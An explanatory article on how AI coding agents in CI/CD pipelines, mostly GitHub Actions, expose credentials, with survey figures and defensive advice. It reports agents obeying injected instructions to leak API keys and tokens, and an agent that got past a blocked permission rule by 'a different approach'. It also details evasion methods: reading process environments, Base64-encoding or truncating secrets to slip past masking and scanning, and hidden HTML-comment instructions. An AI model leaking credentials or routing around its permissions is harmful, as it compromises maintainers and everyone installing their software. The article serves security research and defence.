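# AI coding agents in CI/CD pipelines: how deployment keys, signing certificates and runtime credentials are exposed and protected

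## Build pipelines, coding agents and the credentials they use

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline automatically builds, tests and releases software whenever the code or something related to it changes. Many software teams now run AI coding agents inside these pipelines. A coding agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and is connected to tools such as a shell, file access and a code-hosting interface. The same pipelines hold the credentials a team uses to change its code, publish its packages and run its servers. This creates a security problem because outsiders can influence the text the agent reads and the code it runs, and an outsider who obtained the credentials could ship software in the team's name.

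Most of the public evidence comes from GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, cites GitHub's figure of 71 million jobs a day, up from about 23 million in early 2024. Other services, such as GitLab's, have mostly the same parts under similar names.

### From pull request to release

Suppose a stranger wants to fix a bug in an open-source project that publishes a package, ships a desktop program and runs a web service. She makes her own copy of the repository, called a fork, edits the code there and opens a pull request to propose that the maintainers merge her change. Opening a pull request is an event that can trigger a workflow, which is a pipeline definition written in a text file inside the repository. New issues, comments, a schedule or a person pressing a button can also trigger one.

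A workflow consists of jobs, each made up of ordered steps. A step either runs a script or calls an "action", a reusable component that often comes from outside the project. Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. GitHub notes that because all the steps in a job run on the same runner, one step can use data left by an earlier one. Separate jobs have separate machines. The job is therefore the natural unit for assessing what a piece of code could access.

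A stranger's pull request typically starts a job that fetches the submitted code, installs the project's dependencies (other people's packages that it relies on), builds everything and runs the tests. Because the job runs code from an unknown person, GitHub limits the credentials it receives. A secret is a credential that the platform stores and gives to a job that requests it. When a run comes from a fork, GitHub passes no secrets to the runner except a read-only version of the repository token, the temporary credential that lets a job act on its own repository.

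An important exception is `pull_request_target`, a trigger GitHub added in 2020 because maintainers wanted to label and comment on outsiders' pull requests automatically, which a read-only token does not allow. It runs the main repository's own workflow, with access to secrets and a write token. Houwing lists it among the early design decisions, several of which later led to serious security incidents.

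Once a maintainer has reviewed and merged the change, further workflows run. A release job builds the final package, signs the desktop program, uploads the package to a public registry and deploys the new web service. These steps need the project's most valuable secrets. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that a team can store secrets for a whole organisation, for one repository or for one "environment" such as production, and can require a named person's approval before a job receives an environment's secrets. A workflow gets only the secrets referenced in its file.

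Seven kinds of credential may come into play along this path.

| Credential | What the pipeline does with it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token (`GITHUB_TOKEN`) | Reads code, posts comments, labels issues, sometimes pushes commits | Anything the job's permissions allow in that repository, at worst altering the code |
| Model API key | Pays for the agent's calls to a language model | Use the model at the owner's expense |
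| Deployment key | Puts a new version of the software into service | Replace the running service with an altered one |
| Publishing token | Releases a package or extension under the project's name | Send a malicious version to everyone who installs or updates it |
| Code-signing certificate, with its private key | Signs programs so that operating systems recognise their maker | Sign malware that then appears to come from that maker |
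| Cloud role | Opens a temporary session for managing servers and storage | Read or change whatever the role covers, possibly including further secrets |
| Database password | Gives tests, maintenance scripts or the live service access to data | Copy, alter or delete records |

"Deployment key" has a wider meaning here than GitHub's "deploy key", which gives access to a single repository. Runtime credentials are those that software needs while it runs, such as cloud roles and database passwords.

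Stolen credentials stay useful for very different lengths of time. GitHub creates a new repository token for every job, limits it to one repository and lets it expire when the job finishes, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. What a thief could do with the token before then depends partly on the project's age. The token could originally read and write almost everything in the repository, and Houwing writes that when GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, existing repositories had to opt in. A publishing token can remain valid until somebody revokes it. In December 2024, attackers who used no AI agent got into the build of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, and four releases containing a cryptocurrency miner appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The project's own release workflow built two of them, and the attackers uploaded the other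 two with a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

Adding an agent to a pipeline job usually means adding a model API key too. A job that only labels issues can run with just a repository token, but with an agent, it usually also holds a credential for a paid outside service.

### What a coding agent does in a pipeline

Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, inferred the task of 9,265 GitHub workflows that invoke agents. They classed 38.4% as reviewing changes, 34.4% as triage (sorting and labelling incoming issues) and only 5.7% as writing code. Google also used its own agent for triage and review before it released a version for other people's repositories, according to its *Meet your new AI coding teammate*. Vendors advertise a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* suggests code review, release preparation and migrations, and Anthropic describes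 an agent that turns issues into pull requests and fixes a bug when someone mentions the agent in a comment.

Repairing a failed test shows how an agent differs from a script. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* gives an example in which a failure in the main workflow starts a second workflow, which fetches the failing commit and installs the dependencies. The agent then runs the tests to reproduce the failure, looks for the smallest change that would make them pass, edits the files and runs the tests again. A separate job turns the edits into a pull request for a person to review.

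To script the same repair, an author would have to know the fault in advance. The agent reads the error message and uses it to choose the next command, so two failures may lead to quite different commands. A maintainer who inspects an ordinary workflow file can see which commands the pipeline will start, even if those commands go on to run other people's code. With an agent, the maintainer can see the task, the tools and the permissions, but not the commands the agent will choose as it runs.

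A coding agent in a build pipeline may inherit the job's working files, token permissions and external credentials, according to *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's action relies on read and write access to a repository's contents, issues and pull requests. OpenAI warns that Codex, its coding agent, "has broad access on GitHub-hosted runners unless you restrict it". By default, both companies let only people with write access to the repository start the agent, but a project can change a setting to let others start it.

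### How many pipelines have one

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 GitHub code search that found roughly 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

These counts cover only the vendors' ready-made actions. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that the share of newly detected agent workflows using such actions fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Developers increasingly start the agent from a shell command or use GitHub Agentic Workflows, which compiles a plain-language task description into a workflow. In *GH-AWTrace*, Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026) verified 25,014 GitHub Agentic Workflows files in 5,051 repositories, including forks. They also collected 4.1 million run records, though many of those runs seem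 to have skipped their jobs. Of the runs with non-empty logs, 45% had started automatically on a schedule.

Only a small share of projects use AI agents in their workflows so far. Ogenrwot and colleagues began with 196,938 active repositories, selected without regard to AI, and found that 6,345 of them (about 3%) had at some point had an agent in a workflow. In early October 2026, 4,598 still did. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old. An estimated 44% of adopters drop their agent workflows within a year. The sample leaves out repositories with fewer than 300 commits, so it may not represent small projects well.

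### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

An agent that acts on what it reads is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as instructions. Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes the weakness to the way models take in text. A model receives the operator's request and the web page or email it is meant to process as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is often a victim, from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its own safety rules.

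GitInject's experiments show that newer models refuse many injected instructions, but not reliably. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) examined a labelled set of GitHub Agentic Workflows and found that only 9.4% explicitly addressed prompt-injection defence, although more than 93% set some kind of constraint. Microsoft has already observed injection attempts against several vendors' AI workflows in public repositories.

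An agent is vulnerable to data theft through prompt injection if it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to send the data out.

An agent in a pipeline often has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, as Isbarov and colleagues point out. The private data are the credentials in the job and, in a closed project, the source code. The untrusted content is the issue, comment or pull request the agent processes. A comment on a public issue may be enough to send information out, since anyone can read it. In *GitLost*, Levi showed this combination in a 2026 demonstration by the security company Noma. A crafted issue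 in an organisation's public repository led a GitHub Agentic Workflow to disclose data from its private repositories, and the person posting the issue needed no credentials in the organisation.

A triage agent has to read what strangers write and generally has to post a reply, so two of the three elements are hard to remove without making the agent useless. It can often do without the private data, or at least the credentials, so it is sensible to start by removing those. GitHub's rule on forks does this for ordinary pull-request workflows: the agent may read a hostile change, but the job holds no secrets. Under this rule, a reviewing agent that needs a stored model key cannot serve outside contributors. Some projects use `pull_request_target` instead, and Ogenrwot and colleagues counted 327 agent workflows that do so.

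The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an agent can do damage without sending anything out. If it can push commits or approve changes, an attacker may only need it to do that. Microsoft therefore recommends a broader test, the "Agents Rule of Two", whose third element covers changing a system's state as well as communicating externally. An attacker can also run up the key owner's bill by keeping the agent busy. In a laboratory test with one Claude model, Isbarov and colleagues measured $1.11 in model charges for a single oversized pull request.

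### Three routes to harm

A credential in an agent's job can be compromised in three ways, and a defence against one may offer no protection against the others.

**An outsider steers the agent.** The attacker has only public access to the repository, but uses prompt injection to exploit the agent's greater access. Wang and colleagues cite the case of Cline, itself a coding agent. A prompt injection in an issue, combined with cache poisoning (planting altered files in storage that a later, more privileged job will reuse), compromised the release workflow and allowed an unauthorised package release. An attacker published that release in February 2026.

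**The agent runs a malicious dependency.** An agent that repairs a test will install packages and run the project's code, and many packages run their own scripts during installation. OpenAI warns that if a workflow sets an API key as an environment variable (a named value that programs normally inherit from whatever started them) for the whole job, then build scripts, tests, installation scripts or a compromised action can read it. This can happen even if the model refuses every injected instruction, because the malicious code runs without the model reviewing it. The risk predates coding agents and exists in any pipeline that installs other people's packages. An agent adds to it by bringing another key into the job and, if its permissions allow, by choosing what to install and run.

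**The agent misuses a credential unprompted.** No attacker is involved. The agent meets an obstacle in its assigned task and gets past it with access that nobody meant it to use. Khelifi and colleagues reproduce a log from the GH-AWTrace collection that shows a harmless form of this behavior. An agent built on GitHub's Copilot tried to publish a triage summary through a shell command, but a permission rule blocked it. The agent said it would use "a different approach" and then reported that it had published the summary. It misused no credential, and publishing the summary was its job. This persistence is much of what makes an agent useful, but it would look less harmless if the agent's token lacked the necessary permissions and a more powerful token were available on the same machine.

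## How a job's secrets become readable to the code an agent runs

A program can only use a password or key in readable form, so GitHub has to decrypt a stored secret before a job can use it. After that, the secret's safety depends on how well the runner isolates programs from each other's data, and on a typical runner that isolation is weak. A credential that one step needs is often readable by everything else in the job, including the agent, the commands it chooses and the packages those commands install.

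### From the encrypted store to the running job

According to Douglas's *Environment Scoped Secrets for GitHub Action Workflows*, GitHub encrypts a secret before it reaches GitHub's servers and keeps it encrypted until a workflow uses it. GitHub's *Secrets reference* says that organisation and repository secrets are read when a workflow run is queued, while an environment's secrets are read only when a job that references the environment starts.

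The workflow's author decides how a secret reaches a program, and can pass it to a GitHub action as either an environment variable or an input. An input is hardly more private, because the runner turns it into an environment variable for that action. Isbarov and colleagues list the variable that carries the OpenAI key into the Codex action among the things an attacker could look for on a live runner. The author can also refer to the secret directly in a shell command. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that the runner then fills in the value and saves the finished script to disk, where other programs can read it.

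The runner program, which receives the job and starts each step, also keeps secrets in its own memory. GitHub removes those the workflow never refers to, but warns that a determined attacker can still harvest the repository token and every secret the workflow refers to.

In March 2025, without using an AI agent, attackers pointed the existing version tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action used in more than 23,000 repositories, to a malicious commit. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the altered action extracted secrets from the runner program's memory and printed them in the job logs, where anyone could read them if the logs were public. Attackers can take short-lived identity tokens from runner memory in the same way.

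### Inheritance and the shared user account

When one program starts another on Linux, the new program receives a copy of the first one's environment variables, as the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* describes. In a pipeline, the runner can start a shell, which starts the agent, which starts the test suite, which loads dozens of packages. A model API key set for the whole job therefore reaches the tests as well as the agent.

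A program cannot reliably protect a secret by deleting its environment variable after reading it. Any program it has already started keeps its own copy. Linux also provides a file for each running program that shows the environment it started with. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*, this file does not change when the program later modifies its variables in the usual way, so an agent could load its key, delete the variable and still leave the key readable in the file.

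A more careful agent removes the key from the environment of each command before starting it. The command then doesn't inherit the key, but it may still be able to read it from the agent's own process. Linux gives much less protection between programs that belong to the same user than between different users. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* calls it "particularly troubling" that a user can examine the memory and running state of any of their own processes. Its example is a compromised chat program that takes credentials from the same person's browser or remote login session.

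Yama, an optional Linux security module, can restrict which programs may attach to others, as a debugger does. At its loosest setting, a program can attach to most others under the same user account. Stricter settings allow this only for a program's own descendants, only for administrators, or not at all. However, Linux applies a separate check for read access to the file that shows a program's starting environment, so a command that cannot attach to the agent may still be able to read its key from that file.

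GitHub's hosted machines weaken the separation further. GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources* states that the Linux and macOS machines use passwordless `sudo`, which lets a program run commands as the administrator without a password. This helps jobs install system software, and GitHub discards the machine afterwards. But a malicious program in the job can also become administrator and bypass most barriers between user accounts. Running the agent under a second account therefore helps only if that account cannot use `sudo`.

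Isbarov and colleagues tested Google's Gemini CLI, which removes the model API key from the environment of the commands it starts. Their injected instruction therefore told the agent to look for the key in the parent process. When the instruction arrived in a project instruction file, the agent recovered the key in all five runs. The same instruction in a pull request description failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models. The key was equally readable in both cases, so its safety depended on whether the model followed the instruction. The laboratory test used a workflow triggered by `pull_request_target`, which gave runs from forks access to secrets.

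### Credentials left in files or available on request

Secrets can remain on disk after they are removed from the environment. Most jobs begin with GitHub's checkout action, which downloads the repository. Unless the workflow's author turns this off, the action also saves the repository token to disk so that later steps can fetch and push code, then deletes it when the job ends. Up to version 5, it wrote the token into the repository's own Git settings file. Since version 6, according to GitHub's *Checkout v7*, it has used a separate file in the runner's temporary folder, which the local Git settings point to.

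The change makes some accidents less likely, such as publishing the token in an archive of the whole project folder. It gives little protection against a hostile program in the job, which can follow the pointer to the file as Git does. The file contains the token in Base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse without a key.

The leftover credential may also give more access than the repository token. If a workflow gives the checkout action a personal access token or SSH key, perhaps to download a second private repository, the action stores that credential in the same way. GitHub advises against using classic personal access tokens in workflows because they give access to every repository their owner can reach, both personal and in organisations.

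Isbarov and colleagues tried to print a token from its environment variable in OpenAI's Codex workflow, but the sandbox had removed the variable. The sandbox still let commands read files, including the Git settings that also held the token. When asked, a reviewing agent running GPT-4o mini posted the live token in a comment. The newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did not comply with the same request.

In the same laboratory tests, turning off the stored token reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to six, and the agent still completed all five ordinary review tasks. This change could not protect the Gemini key, which was in a process rather than in the Git settings. Without the stored token, a job that pushes code needs another way to give Git the token, preferably only in the step that pushes.

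Security tests can also miss these leftovers. Isbarov and colleagues compared 69 attacks on a pipeline agent on real runners and in three agent-testing simulators. Fourteen attacks worked on the real runners. Ten of those fourteen failed in one simulator, AgentDojo, and all fourteen failed in the other two. The simulators' imitation shells had no Git settings containing a token, so an agent that obeyed the attacker found nothing to steal. The simulators' designers had not set out to model pipeline runners, but a team that tested its agent only in such a simulator could conclude that the job was safe.

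Package managers leave credentials in files too. After a login, npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, can keep a registry token in a settings file in the user's home folder. Python's upload tools can read a password from a similar file, and Docker may store a registry login in Base64 unless the machine has a separate credential store. Some npm settings files contain only the name of the environment variable that holds the token. A team that runs a private package registry often needs such a login just to install dependencies, so the login is present before the agent starts. If the same token can publish packages, the job has publishing access, even though the maintainers may think the token only allows downloads.

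A job can also obtain credentials that are not stored in a file or variable. Cloud providers run a metadata service that a virtual machine can contact at a fixed local address to learn about itself. If the owner has assigned the machine a cloud role, the service also issues temporary credentials for that role, usually to any program that can reach the address. This matters mainly for self-hosted runners, which a team operates on its own servers or in its own cloud account. Every job on a machine with a role can use that role, even if the team's workflow files contain no cloud secrets. Amazon's newer version of the service requires a program to obtain a session token first, which blocks some attacks through misconfigured web servers but does not stop a program already running on the machine.

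### Install scripts that the agent never reads

An agent that installs a project's dependencies typically sees a few lines of progress and a package count. Meanwhile, each installation script runs under the job's user account and inherits the installer's environment variables. The script can look for Git settings and login files, contact the metadata service and, with `sudo`, search the runner program's memory.

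The agent could read the script's source, but the script may have finished running by then. Turning off installation scripts helps where the package manager allows it, but the package can still run code later when a test loads it.

The repository token's short lifetime gives limited protection. GitHub points out that an attacker can automate the theft, sending the token to a server that uses it within a fraction of a second. The server can change the repository's contents or releases if the token's permissions allow it.

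Since June 2026, version 7 of GitHub's checkout action has by default refused common patterns for downloading an outsider's unreviewed code into a privileged `pull_request_target` workflow (GitHub, 2026). This makes it harder to run hostile code in such a workflow, but the restriction does not cover a malicious package that the project already depends on.

### Four credentials in one job

Suppose a small team has one job that repairs failing tests and then publishes a JavaScript package. The job checks out the code, opens a cloud session to fetch test data, installs dependencies, runs the agent and uploads the package. To keep the workflow file short, its author set the model API key and the publishing token as environment variables for the whole job. The cloud login action makes its session available to all later steps, as such actions commonly do.

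| Credential | Where it sits | Code that can read it | If only one later step receives it | If it moves to another job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Environment of every step, and the runner program's memory | Install scripts, the agent, and any tests or commands that inherit it | Code in earlier steps no longer inherits it, but the agent still holds it | The key has to go where the agent goes, so the team would move installation and publishing away from it |
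| Repository token | File left by checkout, and the runner program's memory | Any program under the job's user account | With checkout's stored copy turned off, other steps have no file to read, but the runner still holds the token | Each job gets its own token, so the agent's can be read-only |
| Publishing token | Environment of every step, the runner program's memory, and perhaps an npm settings file | Install scripts, the agent and its commands, although only the upload needs it | Earlier code no longer inherits it, but may search the runner's memory or alter files that the upload step runs | The agent's machine need not hold it |
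| Cloud session | Variables or a file created by the login action; on some self-hosted runners, the metadata service | Everything that runs after the login | A login after the agent has finished keeps the session out of its environment, but a program left running may still find it | The agent's machine has no session, provided that the machine has no cloud role of its own |

Giving a credential to only one step protects it from scripts in other steps that merely copy their own environment, and from tests that accidentally print all their variables. But the steps share a machine, so a program started during installation can keep running in the background until the upload begins, or replace a build tool that the upload step will use. Code with administrator rights may not have to wait, because the runner's memory may already contain a secret that the workflow refers to in a later step.

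Moving the publishing token to another job protects it better. With one exception, GitHub runs each job on its hosted runners in a new virtual machine, so the agent's programs are gone when the publishing job starts. The exception is the smallest machine type, which has one processor core and runs jobs in containers on a shared virtual machine.

Self-hosted runners need more care because a team may reuse a machine across jobs. GitHub's *Secure use* warns that one job can compromise another by leaving files in a shared folder or by using Docker to enter another running container. Even on fresh machines, an attack can spread through a file that the agent's job produces and the publishing job downloads.

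The team could also store the publishing token in a GitHub environment that only the publishing job uses. GitHub would not read the token until that job started, and could ask a maintainer for approval first. The agent's job would have only the model key and a read-only repository token.

### How GitLab CI and Jenkins supply secrets

GitLab CI, GitLab's built-in pipeline service, gives all of a project's jobs its stored variables by default, whereas GitHub passes only the secrets that a workflow refers to. A maintainer can restrict a GitLab variable to one deployment environment, or mark it as protected so that only jobs on protected branches and tags receive it. GitLab can also write the value to a temporary file and put only the file's path in the environment. Listing the environment variables then does not reveal the secret, but a program that can list them can generally open the file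 too.

Jenkins, an automation server that teams usually run themselves, stores encrypted credentials on a central controller. A pipeline's author can make a credential available as an environment variable or temporary file, either for a marked block of steps or more widely. Programs that start inside the block inherit the variable, as they would on GitHub. Many Jenkins installations use long-lived build machines, where one build may have access to login files left by another.

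There is little evidence about attacks outside GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues repeated a token theft against Claude Code on GitLab. The attack succeeded in all five runs when the instruction came from a project instruction file, but in none when it came from the pull request's description. They did not test Jenkins.

### Why log masking and secret scanning miss altered credentials

GitHub's log masking replaces a secret with asterisks when a job is about to print it. According to GitHub, the runner looks for exact copies of the secrets registered with it and for common encodings of them, such as Base64. It also masks some recognisable types of credential that nobody has stored as a secret, including npm tokens and database connection strings. Masking works well for ordinary accidents, such as a debugging command that prints every environment variable.

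Masking can fail without any attacker. Some cloud credentials are blocks of structured text with several fields, and a team may store the whole block as one secret. If a program then prints only the private key, the output doesn't match the stored value, so it may not be masked. GitHub therefore advises against using structured data as a secret. The runner also masks only the current job's secrets, so it may not mask a credential that arrived in a file from another job.

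A thief can get a secret past masking by altering it before it is printed. The security company GitGuardian found that the altered action in the March 2025 attack applied Base64 twice to the stolen secrets, so the output matched neither the originals nor their ordinary Base64 form. Splitting a secret into two pieces also works. The runner cannot check for every alteration, and the thief needs only one that can be reversed later. GitHub says that masking "is not a true security boundary".

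Secret scanning has a similar weakness. It searches places such as code, issues and comments for text that matches known credential formats, and many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix to make them easier to detect. If an attacker removes the prefix, the rest of the key can look like any other random string, and the attacker can add the prefix back later.

Before coding agents, altering a credential this way usually required running code in the job, but now an outsider may only have to ask an agent in ordinary language. Neither control helps if the agent or a script sends the credential directly to an outside server, because the credential then never appears in a log or on a GitHub page.

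### Microsoft's test of Claude Code Action

A vulnerability that Microsoft disclosed in June 2026 combined several of these weaknesses. Its researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Code Action in their own lab workflow, which let people without write access to the repository start the agent. When a workflow allows this, the action automatically removes sensitive variables from the environment of the shell commands the agent runs. It can also run those commands in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox that gives a program a restricted view of the machine.

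The agent could also read data with its file-reading tool, which ran outside the sandbox because it did not start a separate command. The tool ran inside the agent's own process, which needed the model API key to call Claude. The researchers planted an instruction that led the agent to use this tool on the Linux file that shows a process's starting environment. The tool returned the whole environment, including the key.

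Two more barriers failed in the same test. The researchers expected Claude to refuse to reveal an obvious credential, so their instruction described the task as a compliance review and asked for the value without its opening characters. Claude complied. GitHub's scanner did not recognise the shortened key, and an attacker could have restored the missing part. Depending on how the workflow was set up, the stolen value could have left through a web request, an issue comment or, if the project had turned on full output, the job log.

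Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the running system from outside for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the action's source code and the obscured code of the underlying agent software, and directing its search themselves.

Microsoft reported the problem on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file-reading tool can no longer open some sensitive files in `/proc`, where Linux exposes information about running processes. According to Microsoft, the fix does not move the tool into the sandbox, so the key remains in the process where the tool runs. Any other tool in that process needs its own restriction.

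## How outsiders give instructions to an agent in a pipeline

Microsoft's researchers had to get the agent to read their instruction before they could test any of those protections. This is easy on a public repository, because anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, comment on one or propose a change, and triage and review agents are built to read these submissions.

### Where an outsider's text enters

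The simplest way for an outsider to give an agent instructions is to open an issue. A triage workflow often copies the new issue's title and body into the agent's prompt, next to the maintainer's instructions. Pull request titles, descriptions and comments can enter the prompt the same way. Wang and colleagues also count branch names and commit messages as routes, which contributors choose freely and few maintainers would think of as messages to a model.

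A maintainer may not see an instruction placed in an HTML comment, because GitHub hides these comments when it displays an issue, but the model receives the raw text. Microsoft (2026) found real attempts on AI workflows. One was a hidden instruction of this kind in a public repository, and in another, someone seemed to be using a fork of a large documentation project to try out injections. The security company Wiz notes in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* that Anthropic's Claude Code Action removes HTML comments, invisible characters and some other hiding places before passing the text to Claude. The action does not remove instructions written in visible text.

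Some workflows give the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text with a command. Wang and colleagues recommend this, with tight limits on the commands the agent can run. Fetching the text separately keeps it out of the maintainer's instructions, but the model still reads it. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that the security company Aikido could get Claude to leak a token even when Claude had gathered the outsider's text itself.

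Outsiders can also instruct an agent through the files in which a project's owners explain their conventions. Claude Code looks for a file called `CLAUDE.md`, Codex for `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI for `GEMINI.md`. In configuration-file injection, an outsider adds or edits such a file in a pull request. If the job checks out the proposed change, the agent loads the outsider's file as the owners' guidance before it starts the review, even though nobody has merged the change.

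### Which events run with secrets

GitHub decides whether to supply secrets largely based on who controls the workflow file. Under `pull_request`, it runs the version of the file produced by merging the proposed change into the project. An outsider could rewrite that file to print every secret, so GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks. Under `pull_request_target`, it runs the project's own file, which the outsider cannot edit, and supplies secrets as it would for a run that a collaborator started by pushing code.

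| Event | What the outsider does | Whose workflow file runs | Stored secrets available |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Opens or updates a pull request | The one in the proposed change | No |
| `pull_request_review` and `pull_request_review_comment`, on a fork's pull request | Reviews the change or comments on a line of it | The one in the proposed change | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Opens or updates a pull request | The project's own | Yes |
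| `issues` and `issue_comment` | Opens an issue or writes a comment | The project's own | Yes |
| `discussion` and `discussion_comment` | Starts or joins a discussion | The project's own | Yes |

Wiz puts review comments among the events with secrets, but GitHub's documentation says that it restricts them for forks.

The rule made sense for scripts, because whoever controlled the workflow file largely controlled what the job did. With an agent, the text of an issue can change what the job does without any change to the workflow file. An issue-triage agent therefore gets full access to the secrets its workflow refers to, on an event that any stranger can trigger.

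Two GitHub changes make it harder for an outsider's instruction file to reach a job with secrets. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), `pull_request_target` has always taken its workflow from the default branch since December 8, 2025. Before that, an outsider could target an old branch whose workflow was still vulnerable. The checkout action's refusal to fetch outsiders' code also covers `workflow_run`, a trigger that starts one workflow after another, if a pull request triggered the first. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GitHub planned to extend the refusal to older supported versions of the action on July 16, 2026. Neither change affects an agent that reads an issue, since that agent needs no code from the outsider.

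A pull request from a branch inside the repository, rather than from a fork, gets the usual secrets because its author already has write access. The runner company RunsOn points out that an administrator of a private repository can also choose to send secrets and tokens with write access to runs from forks.

### Settings that admit people without write access

A workflow with access to secrets can still limit who can start the agent. The Claude Code and Codex actions check for write access by default, but this is unusual. Wiz found no built-in check in several other popular actions, including Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's AI Inference, which sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer. With those actions, the workflow's author has to write the check.

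Anyone with a GitHub account can start the agent if `allowed_non_write_users` in Anthropic's action, or `allow-users` in OpenAI's, is set to an asterisk. Maintainers have a reason to allow this, since a triage agent that ignores strangers' issues would be little use to a public project. Daelman calls the Claude setting "extremely dangerous" and writes that an outsider able to trigger such a workflow could almost always make it leak a privileged repository token. Daelman adds that the same attack on Codex would also require a second weak setting, because OpenAI's action removes the agent's `sudo` access by default.

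A GitHub App is an automated account that anyone can register, and it can open issues in repositories that never installed it. Wiz found that once a maintainer had allowed all bots, both actions accepted any App, including an attacker's. Allowing one bot by name was safer only if an attacker could not register that name. Many projects allow Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies. Wiz showed that an outsider could get Dependabot to act on the outsider's own pull request, so the name being checked was a trusted one. OpenAI responded by adding a narrower setting and no longer trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic changed its documentation to say that allowed bots do not need write access.

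A project can also make GitHub hold each outsider's workflow run until a maintainer approves it. Isbarov and colleagues consider this effective only until the maintainer approves the run, because the agent then reads the same hostile text with the same access. The maintainer has to notice the hostile text before approving the run, which is hard when the text is invisible or sits in an ordinary-looking instruction file.

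### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

Aikido publicised the danger to pipelines in December 2025 under the name PromptPwnd. Its main example was the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. A workflow there copied each new issue into the prompt of an agent that could edit issues and had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token. In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido's researchers submitted an issue containing an instruction, and the agent wrote the credentials into the issue's text. The workflow passed the issue through environment variables, a standard precaution that stops a shell from running a stranger's text as a command. This gave no protection here because the model still read the text.

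Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same pattern, but Aikido did not name them and confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found.

*Comment and Control* (Guan, April 2026) describes attacks on agents from three vendors. These too were demonstrations by researchers. The title is a pun on "command and control", the outside server from which an attacker usually directs a compromised machine. The attacks needed no such server because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen data.

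The first target was Claude Code Security Review, a separate Anthropic action that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. It put the pull request's title directly in the prompt and started Claude without restricting its tools. Guan's title led Claude to inspect the running processes and report their credentials as a security finding, which the action posted as a comment. An attacker could then have changed the title to something harmless.

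Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University got the agent in the Gemini CLI Action to post its own API key publicly. They used a series of issue comments, one of which imitated the heading of a trusted section in the prompt.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better defended. GitHub filtered credentials from the environment of the agent's commands, scanned its commits for secrets and restricted its network connections. The attack also needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot, so Guan hid the instruction in an HTML comment below a harmless request. All three protections worked as designed, but Copilot's commands could still read the unfiltered environment of other processes. Encoding the credentials in Base64 got them past the scanner, and the agent then pushed them to a pull request on GitHub, a connection the firewall had to allow.

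### How common the flaw is

Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns in their May 2026 survey. In the first, Prompt-to-Agent, an outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent itself does the harm. In the second, Prompt-to-Script, the text influences the answer of a model that may have no tools, and a later script acts on that answer.

OpenAI's own Codex repository was exposed in two ways. A workflow passed each new issue to Codex and asked which labels it should have, so an injected instruction might have directed the agent's tools. A second job then applied whatever labels Codex named, though the worst outcome of that job was probably a mislabelled issue. Using a model's output in a later step can be far more serious. A workflow template that GitHub offered to all its users asked a model to summarise an issue, then pasted the summary between quotation marks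 in a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early, and the shell would run what followed as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but the researchers found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

To see how widespread such flaws are, they first examined 1,033 actions that GitHub's marketplace or their own searches had marked as AI-related. Only 160 were agents, meaning that they gave a model tools. Another 572 used a language model in a simpler way, and 301 did not use one. Only 21 of the 1,033 offered a way to check who was calling them.

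They then built TaintAWI, a scanner that follows text an outsider can write through a workflow file to see whether it reaches an agent's prompt or a consequential script. It flagged 519 of the 13,392 workflows that used the actions. The researchers read each flagged workflow and confirmed that 496 (about 3.7% of the total) were exploitable, including 343 that were previously unknown. The second pattern appeared in 419 of the confirmed cases and the first in 103, with 26 showing both.

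The percentage varies widely between actions. Each share below is the number of confirmed cases for an action divided by the number of workflows the survey found for that action.

| Action | Workflows found | Confirmed exploitable | Approximate share | Built-in check on the caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
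| OpenAI Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

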